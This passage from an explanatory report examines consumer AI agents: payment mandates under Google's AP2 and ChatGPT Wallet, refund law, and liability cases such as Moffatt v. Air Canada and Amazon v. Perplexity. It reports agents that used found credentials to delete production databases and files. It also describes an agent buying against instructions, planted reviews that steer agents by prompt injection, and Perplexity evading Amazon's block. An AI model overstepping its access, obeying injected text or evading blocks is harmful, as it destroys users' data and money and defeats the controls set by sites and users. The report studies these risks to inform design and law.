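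The protection has a gap for users who connect a database from another company, since the agent may have access to that login. PocketOS's experience suggests how serious such a gap can be. Its agent was working in a separate test environment, a safeguard Lemkin had lacked, but the token let it act outside that environment. Separating test data from live data protects the live data only if the credentials in the test environment can't be used to reach it.

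Deletions have continued with newer models. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 deleted a production database in July after mistaking it for a test one, and that backups recovered only part of the data. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* covers a case in which an automatic switch to an older model may have contributed to the deletion. News stories like these can't show how often agents delete the wrong thing. Better models may well do so less often, but a user with only one copy of their data could still lose it.

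### What narrow access costs a general-purpose agent

If the PocketOS agent had been unable to find a token, it would have had to report the mismatch and wait for someone to spend a few minutes fixing the credentials. That delay would have been much shorter than the weekend lost to the deletion, but limits also interrupt the user the many times when the agent would have done nothing wrong. One five-minute interruption per working day adds up to about 20 hours a year.

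How much these limits hinder an agent depends on how predictable its work is. In OpenAI's own use, Codex seldom needs to leave its sandbox, because programming mostly involves files in one folder. Booking the Lisbon trip involves other people's websites at almost every stage. The user could give the agent read-only access to the calendar and a card with a €900 limit, but could hardly foresee that the cheapest suitable hotel takes bookings only by email, or that the airline sends a code to the user's phone. An agent with only the access the user listed would fail at the first step the user had not foreseen.

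A common compromise is to give an agent broad read access but limit what it can change. At PocketOS, however, the trouble began when the agent looked through files and found the token. Broad read access is reasonably safe only if it excludes passwords and tokens, and if text the agent reads can't cause it to send private information elsewhere.

The agent could also start with little access and request more when it needs it, for one task and a limited time. This works well when a task turns out to need unexpected access, but each request is another prompt that the user may approve without much thought. To avoid this, requests would have to be rare and specific, such as "let me send one email to this hotel" instead of "let me use your mailbox".

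Many services let a user approve an outside program's access on a consent screen. Under Railway's rules, a program approved this way never gets more permissions than the person who approves it. This protects a large company whose employees have limited accounts, but it does little for a founder like Crane or someone managing their own email, because they usually have full control of the account. They could create a second account with fewer permissions for the agent, if the service allows it and they know to do it. Abdelwahab notes that many of Railway's newer customers come in through an agent and have a much wider range of experience than the engineers Railway was designed for. These customers are the least likely to know which permissions to remove, so their safety depends largely on what the service allows by default.

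## Agents that spend the user's money: Google's Agent Payments Protocol

An agent can do many jobs with read-only access, but to shop it must be able to spend money. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) tries to limit that power separately for each purchase. Google announced it in September 2025 as an open standard for agents, shops and payment companies. In April 2026, Google added support for purchases made in the user's absence and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops open standards. In *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, Nawrocki (2026) points out that the donation also helps Google stay closely involved in the field.

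Online payment systems treat a click on "buy" as a person's decision to buy. An agent can also click the button, so the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) requires better evidence of the user's decision, called a mandate. A mandate is a digitally signed record of what the user allowed an agent to buy. The signature shows which key signed the record and whether anyone has altered it since.

### Two mandates for one purchase

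AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, splits each purchase between two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods, and the agent gives it to the shop. The Payment Mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and it goes to the card network, the shop's payment processor and a "credential provider", such as a digital wallet. The documentation for the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a related shopping standard, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds.

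Both mandates contain a code computed from the shop's final offer, so an agent can't attach an approved payment to a different order. The split also gives the user some privacy, since the shop doesn't need to know the user's budget and the card network doesn't need to know order details such as shoe size. However, one company may play several of these roles.

The agent writes both mandates but can't approve them for the user. The user approves them on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model, such as a phone's wallet app. The shop and the payment companies must also use ordinary code for their checks. The designers require this because they consider prompt injection impossible to prevent at present, and the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* tells developers to treat every agent as a potential attacker.

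The signature on a mandate isn't always the user's. In one version of the protocol, the trusted surface signs with a credential that an outside issuer, such as a bank, has given the user. In the other, the company behind the agent signs with its own key to vouch that the user agreed. The second version is simpler to set up, but if the user and the company later disagree, the main evidence of consent will be the company's statement.

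### When the user is at the checkout

Suppose a user types "running shoes under $120, this week" and waits for the result. The agent finds a pair for $109, and delivery brings the total to $115. The shop signs this offer, committing itself to fulfill the order. The agent puts the offer into the two mandates and sends them to the trusted surface. The user checks the details there and approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.

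The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a token. The token stands in for the card and works only for this purchase. The agent then gives the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop. The shop compares the mandate with its own offer and starts the payment. The processor checks that the payment belongs to that order, and then the shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

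For the user, this is much like confirming a purchase before one of OpenAI's agents makes it. But under Google's protocol, an agent that skips this step has no signed mandate and so can't pay.

### When the agent buys later

Now suppose every suitable pair costs more than $120 on Monday, and the user wants the agent to wait for a discount. The agent repeats back its interpretation of the request. If the user agrees, the trusted surface signs "open" mandates, which set limits instead of describing one order. They also specify the agent's key, so no other software can use them. When the agent finds a match on Thursday, it fills in "closed" mandates for that order and signs them itself. The shop and the payment companies check the closed mandates against the open ones.

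| What the user wants | How an open mandate can express it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Running shoes | A list of product codes, with a quantity of one | The shop |
| The right size | Only through the product codes | The shop |
| Reputable sellers | A list of allowed shops | The shop and the payment companies |
| Under $120 | A maximum payment of $119.99 | The payment companies |
| This week | An expiry date or a window for payment | Whoever receives the mandate |
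| Comfort and good value | No standard limit | Nobody |

Even the price limit involves some interpretation. If delivery brings the total to $121, the payment fails, though the user may have meant the limit to cover only the shoes.

The product list is more awkward, because someone who asks for "running shoes" hasn't chosen a specific pair. The agent has to draw up a list for the user to approve, and can't buy a pair that a shop adds on Wednesday. The shop can also bring the user back to confirm if the request doesn't name a specific product. AP2 therefore works better for one of its own examples, "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100", than for a vague request. Limits are optional, so the agent could leave out the product list, but the user would then be authorising anything the listed shops sell for up to $119.99. Developers can define new limits, such as a product category,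 but a shop that doesn't recognise a limit must treat it as failed.

The protection against duplicate purchases is weaker than the price limit. An agent must not reuse an open mandate unless it has proof that the previous attempt failed. Without this rule, it could buy a pair from every shop on the list, each for less than $120. The agent's software has to enforce the rule in a part the model can't influence, and payment companies may reject duplicates but don't have to.

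Open mandates also outlast the conversation that produced them. The specification recommends making them as short-lived as the task allows. The sample mandates last an hour, but a request to buy shoes "this week" needs a mandate that lasts several days. A user who finds shoes elsewhere on Tuesday will want to cancel it. The documentation recommends, but does not require, that agent companies provide a way to manage active mandates.

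### Three purchases that go wrong

If the agent ordered size 9 shoes and the shop sent an 8, the records show that the shop was at fault, because it signed the offer. They also show that the shop was at fault if the agent ordered a size that wasn't on the approved list, because the shop should have refused the order. Fault is harder to establish if the agent put the wrong size on the list, because the records prove that someone approved a product code but not that the user noticed the size. In the documentation's sample open mandate, the product's title is "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold", and the size appears only at the end of the product code, in "womens_9_0". If the approval screen showed only the title, the user would have approved a size without seeing it.

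Suppose the agent gets a poor deal, paying $119 for shoes that another approved shop sells for $89. Every check passes, and the records prove that the purchase stayed within its limits. But they don't include the offers the agent looked at, so they can't show whether it searched badly, favoured one shop or never found the cheaper pair. They also don't show whether the user meant "under $120" as "find me a good price" or "spend up to $120".

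A planted review on a web page could lead the agent to choose overpriced shoes from an unreliable shop. If the agent reads the review after the user has signed, the damage is limited because the agent can't pay more than $119.99 or use a shop that isn't on the list. If it reads the review earlier, the unreliable shop may be on the list the user approves. The shop's signature proves that it made the offer but doesn't show whether the offer was honest. The mandates don't record the review, so they can't be used to identify who wrote it or to show that it influenced the agent.

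In all three cases, the records are good evidence of what each party approved, but not of why the agent chose it. The standard fields don't include the user's original request, which stays with the agent company. The Conversation's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The retailer, the agent company and the payment service may all have accurate records, but the records don't link the charge to the task. The article proposes that the agent company keep the original request and have the user approve a structured version of it before the agent starts work.

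AP2 would prevent the shirt purchase at a shop that requires a mandate, because the user never signed one. Like the ChatGPT Wallet's security check, it wouldn't apply on a website where the user is logged in and has a saved card.

The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents with authority to act for a user to keep real-time records of their actions. As The Conversation points out, the bill would not expressly require evidence connecting the different companies' records.

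### Does the purchase count as authorised?

American law limits cardholders' liability for unauthorised charges. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) gives the usual limits as $50 for a credit card and up to $500 for a debit card, if the customer gives the bank adequate notice. For a $119 pair of shoes, who bears most of the loss therefore depends on whether the agent's purchase counts as authorised.

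A credit card payment is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Another law firm's analysis, Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), concludes that this broad standard arguably covers an agent that goes beyond what its user allowed. The user's position looks worse for debit cards and bank transfers, which come under Regulation E. Goodwin explains that once a consumer has given an agent the credentials to pay, the law presumes that its payments are authorised, even outside the scope the consumer intended. Similarly, the regulation's official commentary makes a cardholder liable when a relative or colleague overspends with a borrowed card, unless the cardholder has already told the bank that this person may no longer use the account.

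The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) also concludes that users would lose their usual dispute rights, and says the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces Regulation E, should update the rule. One of its examples is an agent that pays an absurdly high price a retailer has listed by mistake, which a person would have recognised as an error. By contrast, Lande (2026) warns in *New Reg E Liability* that agents could greatly increase what banks owe under the same regulation.

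Goodwin's reading seems better when the user chose the agent, gave it the means to pay and got a bad result. Lande's concern is more plausible when an outsider has taken control of the agent. The official commentary counts a transfer as unauthorised if a criminal obtained the card or code through fraud, and a user whose agent followed instructions in a planted review could argue that something similar happened. According to State of AI, a website that covers AI security, no court has ruled on how Regulation E applies to agents. Both sets of rules also refer to a person with authority, and software isn't a person. The next section covers this problem.

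AP2 probably makes it harder for users to deny that they authorised a purchase, because a signed mandate with a price limit and a list of products is much stronger evidence of authority than a stored password. That is fair to a shop that did everything right. But people often approve plans and prompts without reading them properly, and a user who approves a list of products this way will have signed a mandate that can be used against them in a dispute.

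### Refunds, returns and the small print

Card networks run a dispute process, the chargeback, in which the cardholder's bank takes the money back from the shop. Common grounds are that the cardholder didn't make the purchase, that the goods never arrived or that they weren't as described. An agent's mistake may fit none of these, because the shop delivered what the agent ordered. Mondaq's *When AI Clicks Pay* describes a likely dispute in which an agent misunderstands a preference and buys a more expensive product, the user calls the charge unauthorised, and the bank and the shop call it valid. AP2's designers leave it to the networks to decide who pays.

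According to Goodwin, credit card users have a better option because they can dispute a purchase of goods that they didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed. Otherwise, American shoppers mostly depend on the shop's returns policy, since no general federal law lets them return an online purchase just because they dislike it. AP2 could help a little by providing proof of that policy. In the documentation's sample order, the shop's signed offer includes the words "30-day returns", so the shop couldn't later deny having offered them.

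The company that provides the agent is unlikely to pay much for a bad purchase. OpenAI's terms cap its liability to a user at the greater of $100 or what the user paid it in the past 12 months, and exclude indirect losses, according to ConductAtlas' summary, *Limitation of Liability*. The cap doesn't guarantee a refund up to that amount, and courts in some places may not enforce it.

European shoppers have more protection because the EU's Consumer Rights Directive lets people return most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, usually paying only the postage. The user doesn't have to prove that the agent disobeyed. The right doesn't cover hotel bookings for particular dates or most travel tickets, so it would help with the shoes but not with the trip to Lisbon. Chargeflow, a company that handles payment disputes for shops, reports that as of November 2026 no law in force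 in the US, the EU or the UK was written for agents' purchases.

| What happened | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The shop sent a different size from the one on the order | Refund from the shop, or a card dispute | The shop must put it right |
| The agent ordered the wrong size | The shop's returns policy | Return within 14 days |
| The agent paid too much | The shop's returns policy | Return within 14 days |
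| A planted review led the agent to poor but genuine shoes | The shop's returns policy, or an untested claim that the charge was unauthorised | Return within 14 days |
| The agent booked a non-refundable flight for the wrong day | Often 24 hours to cancel, then the fare's terms | The fare's terms |

EU payment law is also hard to reconcile with agents that buy in the user's absence. It generally requires payers to authenticate online payments in a way that ties their consent to a specific amount and payee. But a user who signs an open mandate doesn't yet know the final price or, if the mandate lists several shops, which one will receive the money.

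### The ChatGPT Wallet and the card networks' schemes

The ChatGPT Wallet, the payment feature for dots described earlier, avoids most of these questions for now because the user still approves every purchase, much as in AP2 when the user is present. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. The card network then issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date. OpenAI built the wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and initially offers it only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US.

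Buyers keep their card's protection for eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item, while shops still handle delivery and returns. Someone who approves shoes in the wrong size would therefore normally have to return them under the shop's policy, as if they had ordered them without an agent.

Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects users will eventually let agents make purchases within limits on spending, categories or time periods. A category limit would suit a request for "running shoes" better than AP2's product codes do, but it would leave the agent to decide more, including the shoe size.

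The card networks are preparing for the same change. Mastercard and Google developed a companion to AP2 called Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard has also given to the FIDO Alliance. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, calls the two contributions a pivotal step towards a common foundation for trust in agents' payments. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is narrower. It helps a shop confirm that a visitor is a genuine agent but isn't designed to record what the user wanted.

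State of AI reports that American Express launched Agent Purchase Protection in April 2026. Such a scheme would fill the largest gap in the existing rules if it covered agents' mistakes as well as fraud. Card companies have a reason to offer this cover, because they earn money when people trust agents enough to use them, and they may have to handle the complaints anyway. Chargebacks911's *“I didn’t buy that, my AI did”* (2026) predicts that agents will change the nature of payment disputes, though the company sells dispute services and benefits from that prediction.

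### Permission to spend and permission to judge

Wagman (2026) argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that a signature can prove what the user approved, but not that the agent understood the user's preferences or acted in their interest. In Wagman's example, a user asks an agent to book a family holiday within a budget of $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts an offer from the airline's own agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The user authorised every payment, and every company delivered what the agent ordered.

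Wagman, who founded an AI company, calls an agent that always needs approval just "a faster checkout button", so he doesn't conclude that people should approve every purchase. Defenders of delegation can go further and argue that an agent's judgement doesn't have to be perfect if limits cap the loss and refunds reverse most of it. People already let assistants and relatives choose purchases for them, and these helpers also sometimes buy the wrong thing.

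Rough arithmetic shows where this reply works. Suppose an agent chooses badly in 5% of purchases, and a user who sees each order catches 60% of the bad ones, about the rate at which Yan's participants blocked unrequested actions. Approving every order then saves, on average, 3% of whatever a refund wouldn't recover. For shoes that cost $10 to send back, that is 30 cents per order, hardly worth an interruption. For the €410 flight to Lisbon, on a non-refundable fare, it is about €12. The percentages are invented, but the gap comes mostly from the refund terms, so the amount the user could get back matters more than the price.

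This supports one of Wagman's proposals, that mandates include instructions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me." AP2 has no such limit yet, but its developers designed it so that one can be added. Shops would have to state their return terms in a form that software could check.

Refunds work less well when the user doesn't notice the mistake. A user will spot the wrong size at once but may pay $119 for a pair and never learn of the one for $89. Refunds also pass the cost of the agent's mistakes to shops, which can respond by refusing agents. Constantin reports that Amazon doesn't let agents buy on its site and that United Airlines has said it will block them from booking tickets.

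Someone still has to pay for mistakes that no refund covers. In June 2026, Congressman Bill Foster asked whether the law was ready for a payment that "goes off the rails" because of an agent (Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026)). Wagman suggests that the loss could fall on whoever can prevent the mistake most cheaply. When card companies introduced chips, they similarly made whichever party hadn't adopted the technology bear certain fraud losses. By this test, the agent company should usually pay when its agent misreads a clear instruction, and the user should pay when the instruction was vague. The companies writing the payment standards are unlikely to settle this among themselves, because each would prefer the loss to fall on another.

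Neither limits nor refunds deal with an agent that has a reason to favour the seller. OpenAI takes no cut of purchases through its wallet for now, but Wagman warns that an agent company could later earn fees or advertising money from shops. He wants agents to owe their users an enforceable duty of loyalty. If such a company steered a million shoppers to shoes that cost $5 more, the shoppers would together pay an extra $5 million. Every purchase could still be within its limit, and few shoppers would notice a difference worth complaining about.

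## Who answers in law for what an agent does: the Air Canada and Amazon v. Perplexity cases

American payment rules depend on whether a person had authority to spend a customer's money, and an AI agent isn't a person. The same gap appears whenever software misinforms someone, agrees to a contract or enters an account. Only people and organisations can pay damages, so a court has to decide whose act it was. The best-known ruling on this question came from a dispute over a chatbot, with less than 1,000 Canadian dollars at stake.

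### The chatbot that promised a refund

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The website's chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could still get the reduced bereavement fare if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's date. Moffatt bought two one-way flights for $1,630.36 and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because it doesn't give bereavement fares for trips that are already over. Another page of its website stated this, and the chatbot's answer had linked to that page.

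The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) decided mostly in Moffatt's favour. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but it didn't explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". The case became famous for this interpretation of Air Canada's argument.

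Rivers answered that the chatbot was part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement made without reasonable care, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Rivers found that the link to the correct page didn't excuse Air Canada, because customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another. Rivers awarded Moffatt $650.88, the difference between the price paid and the bereavement fare. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

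A negligence claim depends on how much care the company took, so it applies equally when software makes the false statement. Rivers could therefore reach this result without deciding what the chatbot knew or meant.

The decision carries limited weight as a precedent. Business Law Today points out that it came from a tribunal, not a court. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms without giving the tribunal a copy, so a better-prepared company might have had a stronger defence. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools.

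The Air Canada case was easy in one respect, because the chatbot only gave information, on the company's own website, to a customer who had no control over it. A consumer's agent acts on other companies' websites, following a user's instructions and using a provider's software, so more than one party could be responsible.

### Laws that attribute automated acts to people

American contract law dealt with automated trading long before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as, roughly, a program that starts an action or responds to electronic messages without a person's review. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what they did or looked at the terms. Under the official comments, an electronic agent is a tool, and its user is responsible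 for the results. The comments also allow for future programs that act autonomously rather than just automatically, and leave courts to adapt the definition.

If the law of one of these states governed the Lisbon trip, the hotel booking would probably be a valid contract that the traveller would have to honour. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, but it requires the electronic agent's action to be legally attributable to the person it would bind. The Act doesn't explain when an action is attributable to someone.

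UETA does let people undo some mistakes. Suppose a shopper types 11 instead of 1 on a shop's automated order page, and the page gives no chance to prevent or correct the error. Under section 10, the shopper can cancel the order by promptly telling the shop, taking reasonable steps to return the goods, and not using or benefiting from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms.

This provision fits AI agents badly. It covers an error that an individual makes when dealing with somebody else's electronic agent. If the user's own agent orders eleven pairs of shoes, on a literal reading the individual hasn't made the error. Shops also commonly show a review page before payment, which could defeat the claim even if only the agent saw it. Section 10 leaves most other cases to the ordinary law of mistake, which sometimes releases a buyer if the seller knew or should have known about the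 error.

In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when both sides use software. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's trading program sold at about 250 times the going rate, and the exchange reversed the trades. The court looked at what B2C2's programmer had known, found no awareness that the other side would be trading by mistake, and ruled against the exchange. That approach suits a program that follows fixed rules but is much harder to apply to an agent, because no programmer decided in advance what the agent would pay for a hotel.

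California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, addresses the argument that Rivers read into Air Canada's case. When someone sues over harm involving AI, a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI can't argue as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or show that somebody else was partly at fault. The law doesn't specify who is liable, and its wording could even cover a person who typed the request, since that person also "used" the AI.

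### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that when the user asks for a product on Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click. The browser on the user's own computer then contacts Amazon. On the facts the courts have considered so far, Perplexity's servers did not contact Amazon directly.

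Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products weren't authorised to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* reports that Amazon then blocked Comet by its digital fingerprint, and Perplexity released an update that evaded the block. On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer told Perplexity to stop (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*), and Amazon sued in November.

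Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and on its California equivalent. The CFAA prohibits intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation, and people who suffer certain losses can sue under it. In its complaint, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), Amazon argued that trespass is no less unlawful when it "involves code rather than a lockpick".

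Perplexity presented the assistant as the customer's own helper. It said in a blog post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025) that login details stay on the user's device, and it accused Amazon of caring more about showing people ads. In its appeal brief, Perplexity warned that Amazon's reading would let websites use criminal law to block competing software that their users had chosen to install, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026).

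On 9 March 2026, the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which is a temporary order pending trial. It barred Perplexity from the password-protected parts of Amazon and required it to destroy its copies of Amazon's data. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes Chesney's finding of strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals paused the order on 17 March, the day it was due to take effect.

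On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains unauthorised access, and the judges took that word to mean a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes their opinion, "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool". Because the user's browser contacted Amazon, the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users of AI browsers criminals.

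EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, called this conclusion legally and technically right. It fits how Comet works, but it makes responsibility under the CFAA depend on where the browser runs. OpenAI's dots have their own browsers in the cloud, so when a dot visits a shop, the connection presumably comes from a computer that OpenAI controls. Even if a customer gave Comet and a dot the same request and permission, only Perplexity could rely on the August ruling with much confidence.

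The court kept its ruling narrow, writing that "we do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) for what the assistant does. The ruling is also preliminary, so it concerns only Amazon's likelihood of winning, based on the evidence available at that stage.

FindLaw reports that Amazon asked on 18 August for a rehearing before a larger group of the court's judges. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest bid and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

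The case has since returned to the trial court, where the latest reported step is an amended complaint that Amazon filed on 21 September, relying on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the disputed statement is about which computers contacted Amazon, the accusation could undermine the fact on which the August ruling rests. For now, no injunction keeps Comet off Amazon.

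### Why a customer's permission may not bind the site

The August ruling left open whether a customer's permission is enough, because the court found that Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon's computers. The Ninth Circuit's earlier answer, from *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), still stands. Power Ventures ran a service that used Facebook accounts with the account holders' consent. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the rule, a platform can revoke an outside company's access even if users willingly shared their login details, and a company that carries on after a cease-and-desist letter acts without authorisation.

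The court compared this to a bank. A customer can give a friend permission to open a safe-deposit box by lending them the key, but if the friend turns up with a shotgun, the bank can throw them out because it controls the building. Similarly, an online customer can decide who sees their order history, but the shop owns the computers.

A customer also can't give an agent more rights than they have themselves. If the terms a customer accepted when opening an account prohibit undeclared AI agents, sending one may break the contract, even if the customer clearly authorised it. The Ninth Circuit noted that its ruling doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service with users.

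Amazon has also used its terms against a second agent. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported in September that Amazon had blocked Meta's personal agent, Muse, after asking Meta to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

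Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use the details without seeing them. Amazon also compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. The comparison is reasonable, but it supports a duty to identify the agent more than a right to exclude it. A person who sends an assistant to a shop doesn't normally need the shop's consent. Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep agents away, since an agent may skip its ads and personalised recommendations.

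A company that defeats a hacking claim can still be liable for breach of contract. Ropes & Gray cites the dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, which collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the CFAA in 2022. Later that year, the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

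The ruling may leave users more exposed than before. If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, the user is the obvious person to sue when that access breaks the rules. In comments published with McCarthy's article, law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring hacking or other claims against Perplexity's customers. Suing shoppers would be bad publicity, so Amazon seems more likely to block or close their accounts. Yet Perplexity chose to leave the assistant's traffic unlabelled, and many users probably didn't know it had.

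### Four answers to who should pay

The tribunal treated Air Canada's chatbot as part of the airline's website, and the appeals court treated Comet's assistant as the shopper's tool. Neither decision provides a general rule for deciding who bears a loss.

The simplest rule would hold the user responsible as the principal, the legal term for the person an agent acts for. The user chose the agent, benefits from it and can set its limits. A hotel that receives a proper booking can't know what the guest typed to the software, and it couldn't do business if guests could cancel by blaming their agents. This is close to the existing rule. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American agency law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as an agent.

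However, a human agent who exceeds their instructions can owe the principal compensation. Software can't, and the provider's terms often cap what the provider will pay. A user treated as the principal would therefore be liable for what the software does, without a principal's usual way to recover the loss.

The user also lacks a principal's usual means of control. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt examines how principals control human agents through incentives, monitoring and enforcement of rules. He argues that these methods may fail with AI agents, which act at great speed and scale and make decisions that people can't readily interpret. The threat of dismissal doesn't deter an AI agent, and most users can't follow its work closely enough to supervise it.

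A second possibility is to hold the deployer responsible, as in Moffatt's case. The deployer decided to use the agent, profits from it and is usually the only company the injured person has dealt with. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue more broadly for this. Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, and they argue that AI programs have no intentions. If an agent falsely told a hotel that the Lisbon traveller was a student to get a discount, and the traveller didn't know, nobody would be responsible under a rule that requires intent.

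Ayres and Balkin propose judging what the AI does by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and holding the people and companies behind it to those standards. Replacing an employee with software shouldn't lower the care a company owes to others. This seems right for businesses, although a small business that rents a model can't inspect or retrain it. The rule also gives private users little protection, because someone who runs an agent for their own errands is both its deployer and its user.

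Provider liability would put the cost on the company that can improve the model and that learns about failures from millions of users. It can also spread losses. If each user makes ten bookings a year and 1% of bookings go wrong at a cost of €400 each, roughly one user in ten loses at least €400 a year without provider liability. If the provider is liable, every user instead pays about €40 more a year for the service and nobody suffers the large loss. But careful users would then subsidise careless ones, and providers might protect themselves by making agents refuse more tasks or ask more questions. A volunteer who publishes a free agent may also be unable to pay compensation.

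The EU has partly adopted this approach. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so an injured person needn't prove that the maker was negligent. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers the destruction of personal data but excludes data used for professional purposes, so it wouldn't have helped PocketOS. It also excludes purely financial losses, such as the price of a flight booked for the wrong weekend, and it doesn't apply to free open-source software supplied non-commercially.

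The last option is to place each loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, an idea that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in the 1970s. Wagman proposes the same test for agents' purchases. The table shows how the four options would apply to some ordinary mistakes.

| Mistake | Principal pays | Deployer pays | Provider pays | Cheapest preventer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's chatbot misstates its refund policy | The company | The company | The chatbot's maker | Probably the company, which knows the policy |
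| A personal agent books the wrong weekend despite clear dates | The user | The user | The agent's maker | The agent's maker |
| A personal agent emails sixty people because the user wrote "the team" | The user | The user | The agent's maker | Arguable: the user could have named a list, or the agent could have asked |
| A planted review sends a personal agent to a bad hotel | The user | The user | The agent's maker | The agent's maker or the review site |

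The cheapest-preventer test gives the most sensible results, and under it courts can hold companies responsible that the other rules miss. After the PocketOS deletion, for example, the hosting company would be partly responsible. The test's weakness is that it is expensive to apply, because somebody has to establish what the user said, what the agent saw and which precautions were available. No one will hire experts for a dispute over a €390 hotel room, and the provider holds most of the evidence. Goldman has a similar worry about the Perplexity ruling, which invites courts to examine how much a provider does to help its users. He expects inconsistent results and high legal costs if providers become responsible after crossing an undefined line.

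Much of the disagreement disappears if the shop's claim against the user is separated from the user's claim against the provider. A hotel that did nothing wrong should usually be able to enforce the booking, as UETA suggests. The user should then be able to recover the loss from the provider if the agent ignored a clear instruction. For small sums, the provider could owe an automatic refund unless its own records show that the agent followed the request. This would give providers a reason to keep good records, and Kolt also treats the visibility of agents' actions as a principle for governing them. The drawback is that some users would claim they had meant something else, so users would still have to bear the risk of vague requests.

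### Whether one click should shift the blame

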